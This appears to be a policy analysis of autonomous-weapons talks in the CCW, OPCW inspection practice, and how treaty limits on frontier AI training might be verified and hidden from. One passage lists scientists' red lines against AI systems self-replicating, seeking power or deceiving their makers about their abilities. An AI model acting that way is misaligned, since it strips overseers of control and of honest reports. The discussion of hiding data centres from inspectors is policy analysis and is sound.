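The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980. Its main text is mostly procedural, and the restrictions are in protocols, each on one type of weapon or hazard. A state must accept at least two protocols to join and can decline the others. The first three covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. Members later added protocols on blinding lasers (1995) and unexploded munitions (2003).

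By May 2026, 111 of the CCW's 128 members had joined the protocol on blinding lasers, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference papers. Campaigners against autonomous weapons like this precedent because governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war. But blinding lasers were easier to ban than autonomous weapons, because the United States had already decided to give them up and armies could keep the lasers they used for measuring distances and guiding bombs.

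The CCW has a poorer record on mines. In 1996 its members tightened the rules on anti-personnel mines but could not agree to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the CCW, and they finished a ban within about a year. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it. CCW members also failed to agree on a protocol for other mines, such as those aimed at vehicles. The United States wanted that protocol to be legally binding, and repeated this in its *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014), so the consensus rule has worked against the United States too.

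### Why both sides wanted this forum

Autonomous weapons first came up at the UN as a human rights question. In May 2013 a UN investigator asked the Human Rights Council to support national moratoriums on them. Moving the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that November brought in military lawyers and defence officials, and put the issue before governments that were developing the weapons.

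At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, governments that disagreed about the rules still wanted to keep the talks in the CCW. The American delegate called it "the best and most credible forum" and said it had all the key countries, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), an automatic transcript. In another session that week, which the same source covers, Russia said it would be counterproductive to discuss the subject anywhere else. South Africa, which wants to negotiate new rules, also warned against moving the talks.

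Governments supported using the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for different reasons. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want it to bind the countries that make them. Russia values the CCW because its members decide by consensus, which Russia believes protects their defence interests. A government that opposes new rules has a strong reason to keep the subject in a forum where it can block them. Wide support for using an existing treaty is therefore weak evidence that its members want an agreement.

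### From informal talks to an agreed text

Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016. The review conference at the end of 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts, as the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) records. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons. Many governments wanted to negotiate a protocol, but the 2021 review conference agreed only to more discussion. In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to the group's agenda, so delegates had to meet informally.

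In 2023 members asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called this a "carefully crafted formula" in the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. This wording allowed governments to work on the content of the rules while they still disagreed about whether the rules should be legally binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus in early September 2026.

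The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without its operator intervening. This definition excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing. States should keep these weapons under a responsible human command, limit the types of target and the area and duration of use, and be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible. People remain responsible for an attack, and states should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too readily.

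Governments reached consensus partly by leaving things out. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted that the group had restated general principles of the laws of war but not agreed on what to prohibit. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had broad support but was dropped from the final text.

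### What the main governments wanted

The United States prefers a non-binding instrument. In a paper submitted on 4 November 2026, it argued that governments could revise such an instrument as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions. It proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version of the instrument due by the end of 2029.

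Russia thinks existing law is enough. It sees no convincing case for restricting autonomous weapons in advance, expects them to have humanitarian advantages, and would let each state decide how to keep them under human control.

China's position is less clear. It supports developing new rules within the CCW, and in September its delegate asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, without saying whether the result should be binding. Since 2018 China has said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But it counts a weapon as fully autonomous only if nobody can stop it once it is running and it meets other conditions that few armies would want their weapons to meet.

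Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a binding protocol on a short deadline. They argued that members should settle the remaining disputes by negotiating, since another round of discussion would only repeat the last one. In September, Panama also accused some members of using consensus as a veto. If the group could not negotiate, Panama wanted to cut the group's meetings to five days at most.

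India wanted more time for discussion. It asked that any rules leave legitimate research and peaceful uses alone, and warned against stigmatising new technologies.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty have also gone to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to start negotiating. This time the United States and Israel joined the opponents, and China abstained.

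Support also grew among the states taking part in the Geneva talks. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, reported that in August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Midway through the November conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). If most of those were CCW members, they could probably have started negotiations under a two-thirds voting rule like the OPCW's. Under the consensus rule, the extra support could make a difference only if it persuaded the last opponents.

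The UN General Assembly could organise a negotiation itself. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted the same text by majority vote within a week. The vote could not oblige states to join, however. China eventually joined, but Russia has not, and the United States signed without ratifying.

### The decision of November 2026

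*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November after a night of negotiation. Members endorsed the elements and told the expert group to turn them into an instrument, again "without prejudging its nature". The group will set out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should carry out those obligations, and will consider whether the law needs to develop further.

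The group will meet for ten days each in 2027 and 2028, starting on 1 March 2027, and will report to the members' annual meeting in 2028. Its report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. Because the group also works by consensus, either the United States or Russia could block that recommendation.

| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
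|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft by the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Another proposal before the conference | A new protocol | Draft by the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

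The United States got the number of meeting days it wanted but not the slower timetable or a commitment to a non-binding text. Supporters of a treaty did not get a mandate to negotiate one, but they did get an earlier deadline. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots described it as the lowest common denominator. The new mandate goes further than the last one because the group will now write a complete instrument. Even so, members will have spent 15 years on the subject before they next decide whether to make any of it binding.

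### What the CCW supplied and what it cost

The CCW saved governments a good deal of preparation because it already had the major military powers as members, a small UN staff, a regular calendar and a tested way of adding rules on a new weapon. The group led by In den Bosch also got the United States and Russia to accept a common description of autonomous weapons, which the American delegate said had "long eluded" the members. Governments negotiating a separate treaty might have written stronger rules, but probably without those two countries.

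The consensus rule explains only part of the delay, since the United States and Russia would have opposed a binding treaty in any forum. But the rule let them stop the other CCW members from negotiating one there. Article 8 of the convention offers only a partial way around this. Panama wanted to explore it because it lets a majority of members demand a conference on a new protocol, but the conference must adopt the protocol the same way governments adopted the original convention, by consensus.

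Because protocols are optional, an opponent could let one pass and then decline to join. The United States and Russia blocked negotiations anyway. A plausible reason is that a protocol also affects states that don't join. It can make a weapon disreputable and harder to sell, or lead allies to refuse to operate alongside it. India's warning about stigma suggests the same concern. China or the United States might therefore block an optional AI protocol to the BWC, even though neither would have to join it.

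Unrelated disputes also hampered the talks on autonomous weapons. Russia has argued with other members since 2022 about when non-governmental organisations may speak. The annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, and delegations skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. In November 2026 members could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure for their review conference. They still agreed on autonomous weapons, but a separate negotiation would not have begun with the CCW's existing disputes.

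The CCW covers only conventional weapons in armed conflict, so delegates worked mainly on how the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. This made it easy for Russia and the United States to argue that new law was unnecessary. A government that opposed AI limits could similarly argue in the BWC that the general-purpose criterion already bans making biological weapons with AI.

### How frontier AI differs

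The CCW talks concern how armed forces use particular weapons, whereas most proposals for frontier AI limits concern how companies develop general-purpose models. The expert group has not had to decide how much computing power a developer may use or whether it may publish a model's weights. Those decisions would have threatened the interests of many more industries and ministries, and made India's request to protect peaceful research much harder to meet.

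Verification would also matter more for frontier AI than for autonomous weapons. The CCW has no inspectors, and the agreed elements rely on each state to supervise its own forces. A government can accept such rules without knowing much about what its rivals are doing, particularly if it believes it already follows them. It is much less likely to stop training more powerful models if it can't check that its rivals have stopped too.

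Fewer countries matter for frontier AI than for autonomous weapons. Many states can build or buy autonomous weapons, so a treaty among willing governments could restrain many armies even if the United States and Russia stayed out. A limit on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China. But those two could negotiate directly, without giving more than a hundred other governments a veto, as they did in 2024 when they affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

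The CCW case also provides little evidence about trading concessions across issues. Nobody offered limits on autonomous weapons in return for stricter rules on mines or incendiary weapons. The members added a new subject to an existing forum and negotiated it largely on its own, so the case is more useful for judging the effects of sharing a treaty's membership and procedures.

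## Could one inspection system check both AI limits and weapons bans?

One organisation could employ both weapons inspectors and AI inspectors, but they would do mostly different work. The OPCW's inspectors mainly check chemicals at plants that governments have declared. AI inspectors would have to account for millions of chips and find out what those chips compute. They could borrow many of the OPCW's legal rules, such as those for entering a country and protecting commercial secrets, but very little from the BWC, which has no inspectors.

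### How the OPCW checks the chemical industry

The CWC's three schedules group chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, including nerve agents such as sarin. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War weapon that factories now use in huge quantities to make plastics.

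Governments must declare each year which sites handle these chemicals above certain quantities. They report both past and planned activities, as OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) sets out. They must also declare large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, an American rule, explains that this helps identify factories that could make weapons or their ingredients.

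Governments need national laws that require companies to provide the information. In Britain, officials collect it from about 350 organisations a year, and companies and universities must admit inspectors, according to the energy ministry's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires some sites to be declared even though they are too small to be inspected. The inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds, according to India's National Authority CWC, which carries out the convention there.

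| Type of chemical | Example | Sites open to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | All declared sites |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Above 200 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | Above 200 tonnes a year |

For a routine inspection, the OPCW selects a site and notifies the government, usually two to five days ahead. The inspectors enter the country at an agreed airport with approved equipment. Plant managers brief them and show them round, and the inspectors compare the plant and its records with the declaration. They also check that the site is not secretly making a Schedule 1 chemical. If they take samples, they usually analyse them on the spot, so the company's material does not leave the plant. Strict confidentiality rules cover what they learn. A routine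 visit does not imply suspicion. India's National Authority CWC counted 383 such visits to India between 1997 and June 2024.

Routine inspectors go only to declared sites. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a *challenge inspection* of any place on the other's territory, and the accused government cannot refuse. It may get only 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of all its members within 12 hours of receiving the request.

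The host can still protect its secrets through *managed access*. It may cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. Disputes over access can delay the inspectors' entry for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 24 years. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years but never demanded one. A likely reason is that sending inspectors to the wrong building would embarrass the government that requested the inspection and might provoke a demand in return.

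### Declared stockpiles and hidden ones

The eight states that declared chemical weapons stockpiles under the CWC have destroyed them all, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes. India's National Authority CWC records that the last item, an American rocket filled with sarin, was destroyed at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. That was 11 years after the treaty's final deadline, but few other disarmament treaties have eliminated so much under inspection.

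Syria did not declare its entire chemical weapons programme. The OPCW reported in January 2026 that inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared. But since 2014 they had been unable to confirm that the declaration was complete. More than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme in addition to the 26 declared, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026).

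The breakthrough came after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. According to another OPCW report, chemical weapons experts who had worked for Assad told inspectors in August 2025 about an undeclared location, but poor security kept the inspectors from visiting until 2026. In May 2026 a team discovered a large quantity of undeclared weapons and documents, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. By then the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, Shatta (2026) reported for the state news agency that the government announced the destruction of a first chemical missile in November.

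The inspectors had therefore been right to doubt Syria for a decade, but they found the hidden weapons only when a new government wanted them found. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, still does not expect a completely accurate declaration. Inspectors also cannot make a suspect's allies accept their evidence. Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had long since compromised itself and that its discoveries needed careful checking.

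### How inspectors would check AI limits

No international body inspects AI development, so inspection methods exist mainly as proposals. The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². A coalition led by the United States and China would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor the use of both.

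Much of the search for chips would rely on ordinary intelligence work. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, a 2024 survey by Akash Wasil and colleagues, covers methods including satellite and aerial photographs, electricity records, financial intelligence, protection for whistleblowers, inspections of data centres and chip factories, and challenge inspections. The draft agreement would use many of these methods, along with compulsory reporting.

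New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few sites could record each chip and track it to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

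Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing just by knowing where it is. The same chip can train a new model or run an existing one to answer users' questions (*inference*), and the draft agreement would restrict training much more tightly than inference. Inspectors could look for signs of training in power use and network traffic. They could also require a data centre to log its work and then rerun random parts of it on other chips, where a mismatch in the results would mean the log was false.

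Other proposals would limit the hardware. Large training runs need many chips to exchange data quickly, so slower connections between groups of chips would hamper training more than most inference. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless an authority regularly renewed their licences.

These methods are at different stages of development, and some may never work well enough. *How to Catch a GPU* still concludes that inspectors could control the chips they know about, because as a last resort they could cut the power to a data centre and check that it stayed off. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, not commercial or legal objections, and it does not explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

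The draft agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, since these let a developer do more with the same chips. Inspectors would have to interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. That part of AI verification looks much more like searching for a biological weapons programme, where the crucial evidence may be in someone's notebook or memory.

### How small a data centre could hide

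Inspectors would face the same problem with undeclared data centres as in Syria. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15% of the total. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that after further tracing, about a million chips might still have no known owner.

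Large data centres are hard to conceal because they need so much electricity and cooling. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually has conspicuous cooling equipment. One program that searches satellite images identified every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

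How much this matters depends on the limit. The draft agreement uses a rate of 10²² FLOP a week for 16 H100s. If larger sites use their chips equally efficiently, a hidden site could break a ban in roughly the times below.

| H100s at the site | Visibility from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a container | 16 weeks | 307 years |
| 1,000 | Resembles many commercial buildings | 11 days | 31 years |
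| 10,000 | Usually detectable if nobody hides it | 27 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 16 weeks |

A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would be fairly easy to police with satellites, but a ban at 10²⁴ would require tracking chips in quantities too small for satellites to detect. The higher limit may not stay useful for long, because better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. Governments would then have to lower the limit into the range where hidden sites are hardest to find.

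Supporters of the draft agreement can reply that the search becomes easier with time. If inspectors do track every new chip, they need to find only the old ones that governments or companies failed to declare at the start. This is a strong argument for starting early, before more untracked chips are in circulation. Even so, *How to Catch a GPU* finds that a determined government might hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and notes that its estimate of what satellites can detect rests on a single analysis.

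### Chemistry, biology and computing compared

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Chemicals, munitions and plants | Equipment and supplies, though counting germs proves little | Chips, power use and calculations |
| Peaceful uses | Very few for nerve agents, many for their ingredients | Most of the equipment and many of the organisms | Nearly all the chips and models |
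| How long evidence lasts | Sometimes years | A laboratory can destroy cultures in hours | Files can vanish in seconds, but chips and buildings remain |
| Who owns the sites | Mainly companies, with weapons in military hands | Companies, universities, hospitals and armies | Mainly large technology companies and some governments |

Chemistry is the easiest field to inspect because banned work often leaves physical traces. In 1992, investigators collected soil from a Kurdish village that Iraq had bombed four years earlier, and a British laboratory found mustard gas and breakdown products of sarin. A completed training run leaves no such residue on a chip. It produces a file that may fit on a single portable drive, so someone can copy the file and take it elsewhere before an inspector arrives.

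AI is easier to control than biology in one respect, because very few companies can make advanced chips, and chips don't multiply as bacteria do. Inspectors may therefore be able to control the chips needed to train a model, even though they could not recover the model once it escaped.

The timing of inspections would have to change too. An OPCW team might spend a few days at a plant and not return for years. A data centre could complete a banned training run between visits, so AI inspectors would need to stay on site or leave instruments that record continuously. The OPCW has already kept inspectors at plants that were destroying chemical weapons, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty let each side station inspectors around the clock at certain missile factories. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the later New START dropped this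 arrangement partly because of the cost.

### What the inspectors could share

A joint organisation could base its legal procedures on the CWC's. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's copy of the CWC's inspection rules, covers inspectors' immunities, points of entry and approved equipment, all of which an AI treaty would also need to cover. The treaty could also copy the national offices that collect companies' declarations, and the practice of sending important samples to at least two independent laboratories. The AI equivalent of that practice might be to have two teams separately repeat the same section of a training run.

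Managed access would be harder to transfer to AI, because inspectors often need to check exactly what the company wants to keep secret. A chemical company can cover a control panel while inspectors test for nerve agent. An AI company's most valuable secrets include its training methods and the model's weights, and anyone who copied the weights would have the product. The draft agreement acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. Cryptographic methods might eventually let a company prove that it ran only permitted work without revealing the details, but a government would have to trust the mathematics and the hardware.

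Chemists' skills would be of little use in a data centre. AI and weapons inspections overlap most in biology, where an inspector might need to examine a suspected weapons laboratory's computer files. But monitoring AI chips would not necessarily help. The researchers who generated 40,000 toxic molecules used an ordinary 2015 Mac, which no chip registry would have recorded. Inspectors would need access to the laboratory's own computers, whether or not frontier AI was limited.

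Shared inspections could also fail together. Russia had already stopped New START inspections when it suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. If a single system covered AI and biological weapons, a government angry about a search of its data centres could bar inspectors from its laboratories as well. Placing two inspectorates with separate mandates in one organisation would reduce that danger and save some administrative costs. But governments could get most of the same savings by copying the OPCW's rules into a separate AI treaty.

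### Using AI to verify the biological weapons ban

President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his government would lead other countries in enforcing the BWC and would develop an AI system for checking compliance that "everyone can trust". According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, he spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on biological weapons, and his government published no plan. Russia called the idea "brilliant", but in December it blocked the agenda of the BWC's annual meeting.

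The United States submitted no paper on the proposal to the Working Group that month. On 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, discussed it at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help governments complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification mainly at the end and did not explain how AI would help with it. In the 2026 negotiations, the United States questioned a reference to legally binding measures, which does little to suggest that it wants inspections.

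AI could still help with verification without anyone entering a laboratory. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes using it to compare governments' annual reports with budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers in many languages. A sudden order for specialised equipment or an abrupt halt in a laboratory's publications might warrant questions. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly suspected a secret bomb project.

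The same article recommends a voluntary one-year trial that uses only information from outside the sites. Human analysts would review whatever the AI system flagged. Governments could then ask each other for explanations under the convention's existing consultation procedure, and they would decide what the flagged information meant.

The most obvious difficulty is missing data. Of the 113 governments that submitted annual reports, 74 restricted access to them. A system that used only public reports would therefore cover only 39 governments, about a fifth of the convention's members, and would scrutinise the most open governments most closely. Governments would probably leave secret programmes out of their reports, and they could also give the system false information.

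Because violations are rare, even a fairly accurate AI system could also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that five of 10,000 laboratories work on weapons, and that the system correctly flags 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag four or five weapons laboratories and about 200 innocent ones, so roughly 98% of its warnings would be wrong. Analysts could narrow the list with more information, but they would eventually need to inspect many of the remaining laboratories in person, and the BWC provides no right to do so. Even an inspection might not show whether a laboratory works on weapons, since the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon.

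Governments would also dispute who controlled the system. Many would not trust an American company's model to assess their laboratories, particularly if it could not explain its conclusions. Trump promised something "everyone can trust", which would require governments to agree on who ran the system, what data it used and how an accused government could respond. These questions are at least as political as the ones that have divided the Working Group.

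The proposal's defenders value it mainly for the attention it brings. Before the Geneva event, Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged diplomats to treat the speech as a rare political opening, even though AI alone could not close the verification gap. He suggested that the United States could supply poorer countries with AI tools for medical research and treaty reporting, which would help meet their demands for technology under Article X. Zanders, writing in The Trench, was sceptical, and the December event did not impress him. The event supports his view so far, since American officials offered many uses for AI but no verification system.

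Using AI to verify the BWC would not limit AI. The United States could build the system Trump described and still let its companies train models of any size and release them to anyone. Fluegel's version would spread American AI more widely. The proposal might make governments more willing to discuss biological verification, but a state that wants limits on frontier AI would have to negotiate those as well.

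## Which ways of joining AI limits to these treaties are proposed, and who would accept them?

The most detailed plans for limiting frontier AI are stand-alone treaties. Proposals to work through the biological and chemical weapons treaties are mostly much smaller, such as better scientific advice or a promise not to use AI for weapons. The United States and China have accepted less than either kind of proposal would require. In 2026 they agreed to talk about AI, warn each other of serious incidents and keep people involved in major military decisions, but they have announced nothing on biological weapons.

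### Amending the treaties that exist

James Lewis argues in his CEPA article that AI is not a weapon, though it can improve weapons and perhaps create new ones. Since governments already have treaties on weapons, he would ask what those treaties lack. For the BWC, he suggests that the leaders of China, Russia and the United States could promise not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons, or that governments could agree on thresholds for what AI systems may do. He thinks the promise is unlikely for now and the thresholds are premature.

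Lewis also sets conditions for any agreement. The governments must all see the same danger, as Soviet and American leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and want to deal with it. He would not start at the United Nations, and he would not let companies take part as equals of states, because that "risks turning negotiations into seminars". He would keep the number of participants small because he thinks each extra one makes agreement harder, but he expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to demand seats.

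This advice fits poorly with amending a treaty that has 189 parties. In theory, 95 of them could bring a BWC amendment into force for themselves, but Lewis believes an AI agreement without China has limited value. His two preferences are compatible only if the leading powers settle the terms first and then take them to everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their identical drafts of the BWC in August 1971.

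His warning about thresholds applies to any forum. He recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China deliberately proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own. A government could do the same with AI by proposing a computing cap just above what its own developers use. If negotiators wrote such a cap into the BWC, members might not revise it until the next review conference, and by then it could favour a different country.

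Lewis is less worried about biological weapons than most advocates of linkage. He thinks they are easy to make but hard to use, because an attacker cannot control where a disease spreads, and he doubts that AI changes this. His claim that nobody has used them except in a salad bar and a subway car is too strong, since Japan used them in China during the Second World War and someone mailed letters containing anthrax in 2001.

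### Scientific advice and a red line

In December 2025 a group of experts from China, the United States, Russia, India and other countries proposed a more modest link. The group's members had met alongside BWC meetings in Geneva and at an AI conference in Shanghai. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) contains 20 proposals, most of them for national policy. Governments would test the most capable models for dangerous biological abilities, require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, and consider limiting access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. The proposals cover specialised biological models as well as general-purpose ones, so they would apply to design tools that a cap on computing power could miss.

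Only four of the 20 proposals concern international cooperation. One is for governments to consider a mechanism that would give BWC members expert advice on the hazards of AI and other new technologies. Another is only for them to hold talks that would "investigate" possible agreements and institutions. Neither would require a government to accept a limit on AI. Every BWC member would have to consent to the expert advice, but the Working Group's draft already contains a scientific mechanism that could provide it.

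The organisations that endorsed the proposals include St Petersburg State University, a biosecurity centre at Tianjin University, the United Services Institution of India and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. None of them speaks for a government, but Chinese and Russian state universities would probably not endorse something their governments strongly opposed. The endorsements are therefore weak evidence that China and Russia could accept expert advice on AI.

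Scientists had already used the weapons treaties to define a limit on AI. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, issued a statement at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing. They named five red lines for AI systems. One was substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons convention. The others were copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving their makers about their abilities.

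An AI system cannot violate either convention, because only states are parties. The scientists presumably meant that a system should not do anything that would be a breach if a government did it. If governments borrowed the treaties' prohibitions this way, they would not have to negotiate a new definition of a biological weapon or get a decision from BWC or CWC members. But four of the five red lines have no equivalent in either treaty.

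Dario Amodei took his proposed ban on AI bioweapons to another forum, the UN Security Council. The Council can bind every UN member, as it did with Resolution 1540, if nine of its 15 members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members votes against. Amodei would therefore need to avoid five vetoes rather than 189. His proposal's narrow scope should help, since it would not stop any of the five from building more capable models.

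### Treaties that borrow from the weapons bans

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drew on the CWC and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to write a separate treaty on AI. States would ban systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and regulate those above 10²¹. At the rate given earlier, 16 H100 chips would pass the lower figure in about 17 hours. The ban would cover possession and use as well as development, so companies would have to withdraw models they already sell.

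The draft also shares a weakness of the BWC. Parties to the draft treaty would report their large concentrations of chips, but they would promise only to negotiate "in good faith" on an agency to verify the limits, the same words the BWC used about a chemical weapons ban. Miotti would have the parties report dangerous AI development to the Security Council, where the United States, China or Russia could veto action against itself.

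*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses the same upper limit but applies it to new training, so people could keep using existing models. The limit is still severe. The paper estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times as much computing power as the limit allows to train its R1 model, and that OpenAI used about five times as much for a model it gives away. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council and could add others later.

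*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book on the dangers of superintelligence, follows the OPCW more closely, giving its new agency the same three organs. The executive council would have 15 seats, including five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, but no member would have a veto. In an emergency, the agency's head could change a training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. BWC members have no comparable way to keep up with a fast-moving technology.

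This draft adopts only some of the OPCW's rules. At the OPCW, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, whereas under this draft a majority would have to vote for it. A suspected government could block an inspection by persuading only eight members to vote no or abstain.

None of these drafts needs the consent of BWC or CWC members as such. The superintelligence agreement would depend on the United States and China. Its drafters expect almost every other country to follow those two, partly in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions for some that refuse. They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI. The drafters of the annotated treaty do not expect governments to put everything in one text, and they point out that the nuclear inspectorate, the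 Non-Proliferation Treaty and the US–Soviet arms treaties were created separately.

### What governments and companies want

President Trump has offered to help enforce the ban on biological weapons but refuses to limit AI. According to *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Before he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice).

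Xi sounds more willing to cooperate. According to China's account of the meeting, he proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. He also said that they should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which is almost certainly a complaint about American chip controls. China has called for a binding protocol to the BWC. But supporting human control of AI does not commit China to a cap on training, and Lewis thinks that Chinese leaders believe they can manage the risks without a pause. Trump claimed in his post that China, too, wanted to leave AI as it was.

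Lewis finds Russia's thinking on AI risk unclear. But its conduct in the BWC and in the talks on autonomous weapons suggests that it would resist a binding limit on AI in any forum. It would probably also resent an agreement that the United States and China wrote without it.

India has asked for BWC arrangements that apply equally to everyone and for rules on autonomous weapons that do not restrict peaceful research. An AI agency run by two countries would not meet the first request, and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP might well not meet the second. Many other developing countries mainly want technology. They would see chip restrictions as a continuation of the argument over Article X of the BWC, unless the same agreement gave them computing power or models they could not otherwise get.

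Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the act's code of practice lists chemical and biological weapons among them. The act presumes that a model is subject to this requirement if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. European developers may therefore train models, under supervision, with ten times the computing power at which the stand-alone drafts would ban them. The EU's members generally favour verification of the BWC, but the EU itself is not a party and could not vote for a protocol.

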